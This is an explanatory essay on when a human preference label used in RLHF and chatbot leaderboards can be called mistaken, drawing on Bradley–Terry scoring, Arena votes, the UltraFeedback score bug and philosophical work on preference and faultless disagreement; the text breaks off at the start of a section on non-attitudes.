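# What it means for a human preference label to be mistaken

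## What does a preference label record, and what could it be wrong about?

A preference label records which of two AI-generated responses to the same prompt a person, called the rater, marked as better. Developers use these labels to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to rank finished models on public leaderboards. They describe some labels as noisy or low-quality, and occasionally as wrong. This is slightly odd, because developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", as Lambert tells students in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. The lecture shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and a rater who picks the second hasn't obviously made a mistake. If some labels are still mistaken, they must be mistaken relative to something.

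### Collecting the comparisons

Anyone can compare two models' answers on Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types in a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the visitor votes. Votes cast after seeing the names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

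In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had people pick the better of two answers rather than mark each out of ten, because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading scale and a comparison doesn't require one. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

Labels for training mostly come from paid raters, and the procedure varies more than the word "comparison" suggests. For InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, a team of about 40 contractors did the work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that each contractor saw between four and nine responses to a prompt and put them in order. The researchers then split each ordering into pairs, so that nine responses yielded up to 36 comparisons, and dropped the ties. (It follows that a rater who puts one response of the nine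 in the wrong place can produce as many as eight bad labels at a stroke, whatever "wrong" turns out to mean.)

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's raters chatted with a model, chose one of two replies at each turn, and said how strongly they preferred it. The researchers threw out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, using five choices from "A much better" through "About the same" to "B much better". The researchers trained their model on only the 291 clear preferences out of 821 usable judgments.

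The training set usually records only that a rater chose one response over another. It leaves out the rater's reasons and often any sign that the rater hesitated. The report, meaning the label as recorded, is different from the attitude, meaning the liking or judgment that the label is supposed to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that standard practice assumes both that the rater has a preference about the responses and that the task captures it. The stored label doesn't confirm either assumption.

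### From labels to scores

A reward model is a model that takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a single number, its score for that response. Developers train it on preference labels, and then use its scores to adjust a language model so that it produces more of what scores highly. The usual bridge between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

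P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Out of 100 comparisons of this pair, we should expect about 73 labels for A and 27 for B. With equal scores the expected split is even, and with a difference of 3 it is about 95 to 5. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give about 73 to 27.

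Training works backward from the recorded labels, looking for scores that make them as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave it. When A is one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring B. The label for B also has a stronger effect on the scores, with a gradient of size 0.73 compared with 0.27 for A. If 73 in every 100 labels favor A, their smaller effects add up to balance the larger effects of the 27 labels for B, and the difference stays at 1.

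The 27 labels for B keep the scores close together. If an engineer deleted them all as errors, every remaining label would favor A, and for this pair taken alone, nothing in the formula would stop the gap from growing without limit. The reward model would then greatly overestimate how likely people are to prefer A.

Leaderboards use the same formula but score whole models instead of single responses. Arena scales its scores so that a lead of 400 points means odds of roughly 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. A lead of 100 points means about 64 wins in 100, so a model can rank well above another and still lose more than a third of their battles. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, according to the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. The two uses of labels have also begun to merge. Arena now trains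 a reward model on its visitors' votes and has it vote on new models until enough people have done so.

The formula therefore implies that some labels will go against the higher score, but it doesn't determine whether those labels are errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 simulated labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model and compared them with the labels that would have resulted if the higher score always won. The two sets differed in 33.6% of cases, about 100,000 labels. The paper calls this "preference noise", which is reasonable in a simulation, where the labels are generated from the scores. But the simulation had no raters, so none of the differences came from someone misreading something or pressing the wrong button.

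With real people, the labels come first and the scores are fitted to them, so a label for the lower-scoring response could have many causes. The rater may have been close to indifferent, or may have wanted something different from what most raters want. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a rough local approximation and adds that real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the task instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values. Only some of these sound like sources of error. Some versions of the formula, such as the one *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes, add a term for flipped labels, but even in these a "correct" label is one that agrees with the fitted scores. Machine-learning researchers use "label noise" for any departure from a reference they take as true, and the reference varies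 from paper to paper.

### The question put to the rater

Raters answer quite different questions, but the database stores the same letter, A or B, whichever question they answered. Arena's *How It Works* page tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs", to "Vote for the Best", and to "Choose your preferred response". Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, mentions only which response the visitor prefers. Chiang and colleagues describe users as voting for "the better one" in one paragraph and for "the preferred answer" in the next.

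"Which do you prefer?" and "Which is better?" usually get the same answer, because people tend to prefer the response they think is better. But the first question is about the rater, who can sensibly prefer the breezier of two essays while admitting that the other is better. The second is about the responses, so another person who has read them can dispute the answer. "Which fits your needs?" falls somewhere in between. It is about the rater, but people sometimes misjudge what will serve their needs.

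*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives the example question "Which best fits company policy?" A rater can answer that correctly while disliking both the winning response and the policy. Another example asks whether "most people" would find an output offensive, and a rater who isn't offended may truthfully say yes.

Developers sometimes put several of these questions into one set of guidelines, the written instructions that tell raters what counts as better. For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and to put truth and harmlessness first for most tasks. It told them to decide borderline cases by asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". Raters were therefore applying OpenAI's ranking of values, but consulting their own wishes in borderline cases. OpenAI had also told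 raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data. A rater who saw the same two responses at both stages could follow the instructions faithfully each time and give opposite labels.

Even identical wording does not guarantee an identical question. Anthropic asked its raters for the "more helpful and honest" response and largely left them to decide for themselves what helpfulness was. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. (For a second dataset, Anthropic's raters tried to provoke bad behavior and marked the *more harmful* response. Anyone who read those labels as preferences in the everyday sense would get them exactly backwards.)

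### One vote about a cake pan

A vote from LMArena suggests that a label can be wrong, though the goldfish poems make that look impossible. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, describes the vote in a published attack on the leaderboard. The voter chose a response claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan over one that correctly said they differ.

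The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan has 117, so at equal depth the rectangular one holds about 1.8 times as much batter. Surge AI says the voter chose the false answer because it looked more confident, and concludes from cases like this and an audit of 500 votes that the leaderboard is broken. The motive is a plausible guess, but a vote doesn't include the voter's reasons, and Arena's public data don't even identify the voter.

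The winning response falsely says that the two pans are the same size. The label records only that somebody favored that response over the other. To call the label itself mistaken, we need a standard to check it against, and there are at least four candidates.

The most obvious thing a label could record is **the rater's own preference** at the moment of voting. If the voter did like the confident answer more, the label is accurate, and the size of the pans doesn't matter. If the voter liked the other answer but hit the wrong button, the label is a slip. Checking this requires finding out what the voter was thinking, which is hard when the voter is anonymous and left the site long ago.

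One could also check the label against **the instructions**. If the site asked which response the voter preferred, the label may be correct simply because the voter liked the confident one. If it asked which response best fitted the voter's needs, and the voter needed to bake a cake, the label is less clearly correct. A contractor comparing the same two responses under OpenAI's evaluation guidelines should normally choose the more truthful one, unless the other is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and the stakes are low. A reviewer would have to decide whether being wrong about the pan by a factor of nearly two counts as only slightly less truthful.

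Surge AI's complaint appeals to the facts about the responses. One answer is false and the other is true, and anyone can confirm this by measuring the pans. The measurement doesn't show why the voter chose the false answer. The voter may have believed the confident answer and chosen it for that reason, in which case the choice rested on a mistake about the pans. But a voter who knew that the pans differ and just liked the tone made no such mistake. Anyone using this standard has to say whether a label is mistaken only if a false belief led to the choice, or whenever it favors a false answer.

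The last candidate is the voter's **reflective judgment**, meaning what the voter would endorse after more information, thought or argument. The test is whether the voter would stand by the vote after, say, measuring both pans or seeing a 9-by-13 recipe overflow the round one. The facts matter here too, but only through how they would affect the voter's judgment. One voter might learn the true sizes and keep the vote, having only wanted to pick the model that wrote more confidently. Another might learn nothing new about pans but decide on a second reading that a confident manner was a poor reason for the vote.

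## Why does it seem that a preference cannot be wrong?

None of these standards seems to suit the goldfish poems. Suppose one rater, Ana, likes the second poem more and another, Ben, likes the first. Nobody would ask which of them got it right, and it would be absurd for a company to retrain Ben because of his answer. We would naturally say that there is no wrong answer.

People who say a preference cannot be wrong can mean at least four things. They can mean that Ana is the best authority on what she likes, that preferring a poem just means choosing it, that two people can disagree about a poem without either being at fault, or that Ana's preference should count as much as Ben's. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other three, and each rules out a different sort of mistake.

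### Ana's authority about what she likes

Spelled out as an argument, the appeal to authority goes like this:

1. A label reports which of two responses the rater likes more.
2. If a rater sincerely thinks that she likes one response more, then she does.
3. So a rater's label is never wrong.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because a label isn't a sincere thought. It is a letter in a database. Ana has a liking for the second poem, she has a belief about what she likes, and then she presses a button. Her authority covers the step from the liking to the belief. It does nothing for the step from the belief to the button. (People are excellent authorities on their own names, and they still mistype them.)

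First-person authority applies to a person's preference, but her report of that preference can still be wrong. The same authority can help show that a report is wrong. If Ana says she meant to press the other button, we should normally believe her because she knows what she likes, which is also why we believed her original label.

The premise about sincere thoughts is also stronger than it needs to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes people who seem to have no preference between two things only because they haven't reflected enough, and who could discover one by introspection or observation. If that happens, a person can have a preference without knowing it. It is safer to say that Ana is better placed than anybody else to know what she likes, which gives developers a good reason to trust her without making her infallible. (If she has no settled liking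 at all, she has nothing to be an authority about.)

Her authority is narrow, too. A doctor or an accountant may know better than she does which response fits her needs.

### Preference defined as choice

Economists once avoided distinguishing the attitude from the report by defining preferences in terms of choices. Paul Samuelson proposed this in 1938 as a way to stop talking about mental states. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in the resulting theory of revealed preference, choice comes first, and a preference ordering only represents it formally.

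On this definition, preferring the first poem means choosing it when both are on offer. Ana chose the first poem, so she preferred it, and this time the conclusion does follow. If the definition is right, Ana cannot have pressed the wrong button, because whichever button she pressed was the one for the poem she preferred.

Suppose Ana groans as soon as she has voted, says that she meant the other poem, and presses the back button. Most of us would say that she hit the wrong key, but a strict revealed-preference theorist, who defines preference by choice, can't say that. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) points out that if you choose x over y and then promptly do the opposite, the theorist has to conclude either that you are inconsistent or that your preferences are changing. On this account, Ana preferred the first poem when she voted for it and changed her preference a moment later.

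Sen, an economist and philosopher, was criticizing economists' picture of people as always pursuing their own interests. If whatever you choose counts as what you prefer, and your utility is just a number attached to your preferences, then an egoist and a "raving altruist" both maximize their own utility "in this enchanted world of definitions". Sen calls the approach "a robust piece of evasion". It makes altruists selfish by definition, without any evidence about their motives. The same definitions rule out slips, such as misclicks, without anyone having checked for them.

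Sen also complains that the theory explains behavior by preferences and then defines preferences by behavior. Sen admits that the theory isn't quite empty, because it requires people's choices to be consistent with each other, and they might not be. But this requirement does little to test a single label, because a rater who sees a pair of responses only once cannot be inconsistent about that pair.

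Sen raises two further, more direct objections. We can learn what people prefer in other ways, such as from what they tell us. And a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen doubts that one ordering can represent a person's interests, welfare, judgments and actual choices all at once. Similarly, developers read a preference label as a record of what the rater liked, what would help the user, and the rater's judgment of quality, but we can be certain only that it records which button the rater pressed.

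The word "revealed" implies that a preference is separate from the choice that reveals it. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* reports Sen's argument that it is then an open question whether a given choice reveals the preference.

Few economists now fully accept Samuelson's view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that preferences are real mental states that scientists may infer without observing, much as physicists infer electrons. Hédoin, in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, assesses a reply from the theory's remaining defenders. They argue that Sen's objections don't harm the modern theory, because it leaves out people's motives without implying that they have none.

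Equating preference with choice may be reasonable for an economist who wants to predict how much coffee a city will buy, because the occasional customer who grabs the wrong jar hardly affects the total. A defender of revealed preference might also define a person's preference by what they would choose over many similar occasions, instead of by a single choice. This definition is better, but it allows a label to be mistaken, because a single choice can depart from the pattern. It's hard to see how the revealed-preference theorist can have both a sensible notion of preference and a guarantee that each label is correct.

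Separating preferences from choices carries its own risk. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticizes economists who treat inconsistent decisions as mistakes and then reconstruct what a perfectly rational person inside the real one would have wanted. But slips are possible even if no such inner person exists, because the preference that a slip misreports belongs to the actual Ana, with all her quirks.

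### Disagreement without fault

Suppose Ana and Ben now argue about which poem is *better*, not just which one Ana likes. She believes the second one is, and he believes it isn't. Many people would say neither has made a mistake, and philosophers call this a faultless disagreement.

Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* gives the standard definition of a faultless disagreement, in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Kölbel's examples include two people who disagree over whether Matisse is better than Picasso, after both have seen plenty of the paintings and thought about them. The argument that neither verdict can be wrong when two people disagree about which of two poems is better has two premises, that such judgments are matters of taste and that people who disagree about matters of taste need not have made any mistake.

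But Kölbel also gives a simple argument that this is impossible. Applied to the poems, it runs:

1. Ana believes that the second poem is better, and Ben believes that it isn't.
2. Suppose that it is better. Then Ben believes something untrue.
3. Suppose that it isn't. Then Ana believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. So either Ana or Ben has made a mistake.

(Ben only has to deny that the second poem is better. If a form with no option for a tie makes him mark the first one as better, and the poems are in fact equally good, then he and Ana are both wrong.)

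The assumption that neither Ana nor Ben is mistaken leads to a contradiction, even if there is no fact of the matter about poems and we therefore aren't entitled to suppose that the second is either better or not. *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement* (Wright, 2021) shows why. If the second poem were better, Ben would be mistaken, so it isn't better. But then Ana is mistaken, which contradicts the assumption.

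One could accept the conclusion and say that Ana or Ben must be wrong, even if nobody will ever find out which. Kölbel calls this realism and objects that it doesn't explain why we treat arguments about taste so differently from arguments about how many people are in a room. The other replies are meant to preserve that difference.

**Contextualists** say that when Ana calls the second poem better, she means that it is better by her standards, or perhaps just that she prefers it, while Ben is talking about his own standards. Both are right, just as two people can both truthfully say "I'm hungry". The problem is that Ana and Ben seem to disagree, and on this view they don't.

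Kölbel has another objection to the view that "better" only means "preferred by me", and it matters a good deal for labels. Say that on Monday Ana believes both that the second poem is better and that she prefers it. By Wednesday she has reread the poems and changed her mind. She now thinks that her first belief was false, because the poem isn't better, and that her second was true, because on Monday she did prefer it. That is a sensible thing to think, but if "better" only meant "preferred by me", she would have to say that both beliefs were true.

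An **expressivist** says that when Ana calls the poem better, she is expressing an attitude, a little like applauding, and not stating anything true or false. Kölbel replies with a dilemma. If the verdicts, like applause, can't contradict each other, then Ana and Ben aren't disagreeing. More sophisticated expressivists allow that the verdicts can contradict each other, but then they should accept that judging the second poem better is a mistake if it isn't better. The argument against faultless disagreement then still works, without using the word "true".

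**Relativists**, including Kölbel, say that Ana and Ben disagree about a single claim, which can be true from one perspective and false from another. In Peter Lasersohn's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism, a sentence about taste is true or false only relative to a time, a possible world and a judge. The premise that it is a mistake to believe something untrue then means that it is a mistake to believe something untrue *from your own perspective*, so Ana and Ben can disagree without either being mistaken.

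Whether this works depends on whose perspective Ana uses to judge Ben's belief. If she uses her own, the belief is false, so she has to regard him as mistaken. Palmira presses this point in *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, since the original intuition was that Ana could disagree with Ben and still think he had done nothing wrong. If she uses his perspective, she can call the belief true, but then Wright doubts that they disagree at all. They are like someone in New York who says it is stiflingly hot and someone in Scotland who says it is cool.

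Wright's own solution is to weaken what "false" means in matters of taste. Ana thinks Ben's view is false, but she means only that she disagrees with it, not that he has missed anything. This keeps both the disagreement and the tolerance, though skeptics may feel that it does so by stipulation.

Developers don't have to wait for philosophers to settle this. If one of these theories succeeds and there are faultless disagreements about poems, then two opposed verdicts can both be free of fault, but it doesn't follow that any particular verdict is. Kölbel says explicitly that some disputes about taste involve a mistake. His example is a man who ranks one film star's looks above another's because he has forgotten what the other looked like. If Ben skipped the last line of the second poem, his verdict could be faulty in the same way.

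Wright distinguishes between the fault of getting the answer wrong and the fault of reaching it in a bad way. One can occur without the other. For example, a rater who votes without reading either response may pick the better one by luck.

Faultless disagreement also has nothing to do with slips, since a person can press the wrong button without disagreeing with anyone. Suppose Ana prefers the second poem and Ben prefers the first, but Ana's finger slips and she selects the first. The database will show two matching labels, and Ana's will be wrong because it doesn't match her preference.

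### Equal standing

Finally, people who say there is "no wrong answer" can mean that each person's preference deserves equal standing. This claim is closer to politics than to the philosophy of language. On this view, nobody should throw out Ana's label as wrong, because doing so puts somebody else's preference above hers.

The view that a preference cannot be wrong has some merit, especially when a developer has hired a few dozen raters for a model that will serve millions of people. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) observes that data labelling usually assumes each item has one true label, which annotators identify imperfectly. But reasonable people who fully understand the task may still give different answers, and then the true label is undefined. In such cases, a developer would be wrong to count the minority's answers as errors, because they reflect a difference of opinion.

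But giving people's preferences equal standing doesn't imply that their labels record those preferences accurately. If a voter marks the wrong box on a ballot, insisting that the mark must be right doesn't show the voter respect. Similarly, if Ana slipped, counting her label as it stands gives her preference no weight and Ben's double, so equal standing is a reason to correct the label.

Giving every label the same weight doesn't obviously satisfy it, either, because a rater who supplies 100 labels then has about 100 times as much influence as a rater who supplies one. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* warns that simple averaging, despite its democratic history, may disregard the people an issue affects most.

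### "I like it more" and "it is better"

The intuition that a preference label cannot be wrong is strongest when the label means "I like this one more". But labels often have to mean "this one is better", and people treat the two statements differently in ordinary conversation. Wright describes a diner who says the sushi is delicious, notices that everyone else at the table regrets ordering it, and retreats to "Well, I am enjoying it at any rate."

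Wright lists four things that can defeat the bolder claim but not the modest one. A person's reactions may be unstable, as when they enjoy a card game some evenings and are bored by it on others. Other people may not share those reactions. Moral considerations may override them. When the comedian Tommy Cooper slid down the stage curtain, the audience laughed until they realized he was having a fatal heart attack. They had found it funny, although it wasn't. Finally, the person may be in an unusual state, such as having a mouth full of toothpaste.

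A rater who has reached the two-hundredth poem of a shift may truthfully report liking the shorter of two poems but be too tired to judge which is better. The label is then an accurate record of what the rater liked, but poor evidence of quality.

Kölbel suggests that the more closely a judgment is tied to the person making it, the more room there is for different verdicts to be equally good. Finding sardines tasty goes with wanting to eat them, and people's palates differ, so it would be unreasonable to demand that everybody agree, as we would about the number of chairs in a room. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly places labelling tasks on a scale from the observable to the subjective. Disagreement only obscures the answer in an observable task, such as counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document. In the most subjective tasks, written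 definitions can't capture everything that matters, and we should expect valid disagreement.

Judging a poem is largely subjective, but some verdicts are still hard to defend. If a user asks for a poem about an optimistic goldfish and one response is about a gloomy trout, a rater may like the trout poem more but would struggle to justify calling it the better answer to that request.

With **code**, much of the question is closer to counting Susans. Suppose two responses each offer a function to find the median of a list, and one function returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 10, whose median is 2.5. A rater may like that function's style, but it doesn't do what the user asked, and anybody can confirm this by running it. If both functions work, but one is terse and the other is long and full of comments, two good programmers may disagree about which is better, and it isn't clear that either has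 to be wrong.

Medical advice also mixes the two. When a user asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day, one response might give the usual maximum of 4 grams, and another, in a much kinder tone, might give 10, which is enough to damage the liver. Ben may well like the kinder response more, and nobody can correct him about that. But if he says it is better medical advice, he is wrong, even if every other rater agrees with him. If two responses about a knee operation are both accurate, but one leans towards surgery and the other towards living with the pain, people who care differently about pain, risk and recovery time can rank them differently, and medical knowledge alone can't settle who is right.

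So whether a comparison has a wrong answer depends on how the two responses differ, not on the subject of the prompt. When one response is more accurate and the other is clearer or kinder, two raters can agree about every fact and still disagree about which is better overall, because they weight those qualities differently. Outside poetry, the view that there is no wrong answer is most convincing in these cases. Even then, some weightings are very hard to defend. Someone who thinks the confident answer about the cake pans was better, and not merely more likeable, has to explain why a confident manner should matter more than the size of the pan to a person about to bake the cake.

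## Can a label misreport what its rater preferred?

Perhaps the person who voted on the cake pans preferred the correct answer and pressed the wrong button. In that case the label is wrong because of a slip, meaning that the rater preferred one response at the moment of labelling and the database recorded the other. We can call this label wrong without measuring the pans or having a theory of taste.

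This definition is narrow. The rater must have had a preference, so a label from someone with no view on the matter isn't a slip. It has to be the preference she had at that moment, so changing her mind on Thursday doesn't turn Monday's label into a slip. And her reasons don't matter. A rater who prefers an answer because she wrongly believes it is true, and who marks that answer, has reported her preference accurately. (If the guidelines ask for a judgment instead of a liking, the same definition applies to the judgment.)

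### How the wrong letter gets into the database

The simplest way a label can misreport its rater's preference is through a misclick. A rater can also press the button she intended but misunderstand what it means. For example, a rater who moved from Anthropic's helpfulness task to its task of marking the more harmful reply, and kept marking the nicer one, would have got every label in the second task backwards.

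A reversed scale distorts the scores more than occasional misclicks do. In the earlier example, the scores of the two responses differ by 1, so about 73 in 100 raters prefer A. If every rater misclicks 5% of the time, about 71 in 100 labels will favor A, and the Bradley–Terry model will still score A higher, by just under 0.9. If all the raters read the scale backwards, only about 27 in 100 labels will favor A, and the model will wrongly score B higher by 1.

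Raters can also lose track of which response is which. Someone might read two long answers, prefer A, and remember it as B by the time they scroll down to the buttons.

Inattention is harder to classify. A rater who reads both answers, prefers A and absent-mindedly presses B has misreported her preference. One who skims both, likes the look of B and presses B has accurately reported a poorly informed preference. One who reads neither has no preference to misreport. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments because the response pairs were incomplete, or because participants had failed attention checks or behaved abnormally in other ways. This is a sensible way to remove unreliable raters, but it doesn't show that any particular label was misreported, since someone who presses A or B at random will match her own preference about half the time.

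Finally, software can record the wrong preference after the rater has answered. The participants in that study compared a response that drew on their personal memories with one that didn't, and saw them marked only as A and B. The researchers' code then had to translate each letter back into "with memory" or "without memory". Nothing suggests that it failed, but if it had swapped the two for some pairs, those labels would have been wrong even though the participants had reported their preferences correctly.

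Only the definition of preference as choice implies that a misclick can't misreport a preference. The other readings of "no wrong answer" concern the preference itself, so they leave room for errors in reporting it. Even the strictest revealed-preference theorist, who defines preference as choice, must accept that faulty software can make a label wrong. If Ana chose the first poem and the database stored the second, the record misstates her choice.

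### A bottom score that became a 10

The clearest documented case of an error made after the judgment comes from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset whose rater was an AI. It contains four responses to each of about 64,000 instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed every response in two ways. In one, GPT-4 saw all four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In the other, it saw one response at a time, wrote a critique of it and gave it an overall score.

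In November 2023 Argilla, a company that makes tools for inspecting training data, sorted the responses by overall score and found that many at the top had a score of 10 but a highly negative critique. Argilla developer dvsrepo (2023) reported in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that responses with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high ones such as 10. One of the critiques under discussion was that a response meant to play a bank's customer-service chatbot contained no output.

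Suppose GPT-4 scored four responses 8, 7, 6 and 1. If the 1 is recorded as a 10, the response GPT-4 rated lowest wins all three of its comparisons. A developer who trains a model to imitate the top-scoring response will then train it to imitate the worst one.

This is an error whether or not GPT-4 prefers anything, because GPT-4 produced the critique and the score in the same procedure, and the stored score contradicts the critique. Anyone can read the response to find out which of the two is wrong, and if the response is blank, the score of 10 is wrong.

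The number of bad scores is less certain. Argilla had narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. To find them, its developers ran the critiques through a program that classifies text as positive or negative, and found about 1,800 that looked negative despite a top score. But the program rated the complaint about the missing output as positive, with 99% confidence, so the search evidently missed some.

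*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a much larger figure, with the bug changing the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. The figure seems to come from Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, which reports a different chosen response in about 30,000 of 63,000 cases. But Argilla had replaced the overall score with the average of the four separate ratings, rather than only repairing the bad scores.

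So most of those 30,000 changes probably aren't corrections. A response can have the best average rating and only the second-best overall score even if every number was recorded correctly. *Helpful or Safe?*, a paper about the same dataset, argues that reducing the four ratings to a single verdict forces a choice between values when, for example, helpfulness conflicts with safety. The original label isn't a misreport just because someone who combines the ratings differently makes a different choice.

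### Catching a person's slip

Argilla could find the bug because the dataset held two records of each judgment, a score and a critique. Human raters can leave a second record too, if someone asks them for a reason. A rater who marks A and writes "B answers the question and A doesn't" has very probably slipped. If she writes only that B is more accurate, the evidence is weaker, because she may have noticed this and still preferred A for its tone. (She could also have marked the right response and mixed up the letters in her note.)

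*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave participants an optional box for an explanation. The paper prints two comparisons in full, and both participants left the box empty.

The rater should also write her reason before the software shows her which response it has recorded. Wu found that people often defend a response they had rejected when an experimenter presents it as their choice.

The other good evidence is an immediate correction, like Ana's when she groaned and pressed the back button. The rater's exact words matter, though, because "I meant the other one" describes a slip, while "On second thought, the other one" describes a new preference and leaves the first label correct.

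Arena shows visitors the models' names after they vote, which makes corrections harder to trust because someone who has just voted against a favorite has a motive to claim a misclick. A confirmation screen before the names appear would avoid this, but it would require an extra click from everyone.

Software faults are easier to check, because an engineer can press A and see what the database stores.

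### Two votes out of 57,477

Even a very odd vote is hard to classify without a reason or a correction. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the most influential votes on several leaderboards. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models. They then deleted the votes that contributed most and recalculated the scores exactly.

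Deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, though the paper is inconsistent about which was ahead. In each deleted vote, one of these two models had lost to a much weaker one. One user asked how to write Python classes that other people could install, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. The other, a computer science student, wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV, and preferred the answer from a model in 45th place.

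These look like mistakes. On the Python question, GPT-4 gave detailed instructions with code, while Vicuna gave a brief outline that broke off abruptly. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News (*Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*) that in some cases one model seemed to have clearly done better, but the user chose the other. Broderick added that "we can never know what was in the user's mind at that time". The user might have misclicked, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

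Only some of these possibilities are slips. A user who didn't know which answer was better, and picked one anyway, may have had no preference to misreport. The user may also have wanted a short answer and got one, a possibility Broderick didn't mention. Huang and colleagues, who had another AI model, GPT-5.1, compare the responses, describe the two votes as atypical of what users might prefer, but an atypical vote may still accurately record what the user preferred.

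The way the researchers found the votes doesn't help us tell whether the raters misreported their preferences. An unexpected label changes Bradley–Terry scores more than an expected one, so a search for influential votes will tend to find upsets whether or not any rater made a mistake. Some influential votes aren't upsets. Deleting one vote in which the tenth-placed model had beaten the eleventh was enough to change the top ten.

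The researchers also ran their test on results from professional basketball. Deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed which team came first, even though none of the results came from a misclick. A few results can determine who ranks first simply because the leaders are close.

The study shows how much a slip could matter if it affected an influential vote. Correcting a slip would move the scores further than deleting the vote, because the vote would then count for the other side. The study doesn't show how often people slip, or that a few random slips would usually change the leader. When the researchers deleted 0.1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 57 of them, the same model stayed first in 97 of 100 trials. When they deleted 1%, it stayed first in 77.

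They recommend asking voters how confident they are. This would help identify voters who didn't know which answer was better, but someone who misclicks without noticing may well report high confidence.

### Asking again three days later

Another way to look for errors is to put the same question to the same person twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs of responses again, without seeing their earlier answers. The researchers counted how often they preferred the same response, ignoring changes in how strongly they preferred it:

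| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These rates are low, since picking a side at random would produce a match about half the time. They are also imprecise. With only 29 comparisons, the result for slight preferences is compatible with a true rate between about 40% and 75%, and the gap between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance. Each participant made several comparisons, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

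The first label is a slip if it doesn't match what the participant preferred when she gave it. The second label records what she preferred on the second occasion, and she may have changed her mind in between or been nearly indifferent both times. So the second labels don't show that about a third of the first labels were wrong.

Her situation may have changed too. One participant in the study had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. The response without memories gave a long plan running from that day to the next morning, and the participant marked it as much better. Three days later the presentation would have been over, so a different rating of the plan would be very little evidence about the original rating.

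Giving the same answer twice doesn't show that the first label was right. A rater who reads the scale backwards on Monday will probably read it backwards on Thursday, and her labels will agree even though both misreport her preference. Many mixtures of slips, indifference and changed minds could produce a repeat rate of 68%.

Participants repeated their slight preferences less reliably, so the researchers left those preferences out when they built and tested their model. That may well have given them a clearer training signal. But someone who mildly preferred B on Monday and marked "B slightly better" labelled the pair correctly, even if she marked it differently on Thursday.

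## What if the rater had no settled preference?

A label can be a slip only if the rater had a preference to misreport, and a rater won't have one about every pair. She may not prefer either of two polite replies to "thank you", but the form still requires her to choose A or B. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no view on the matter a non-attitude.

### Thirteen voters in twenty

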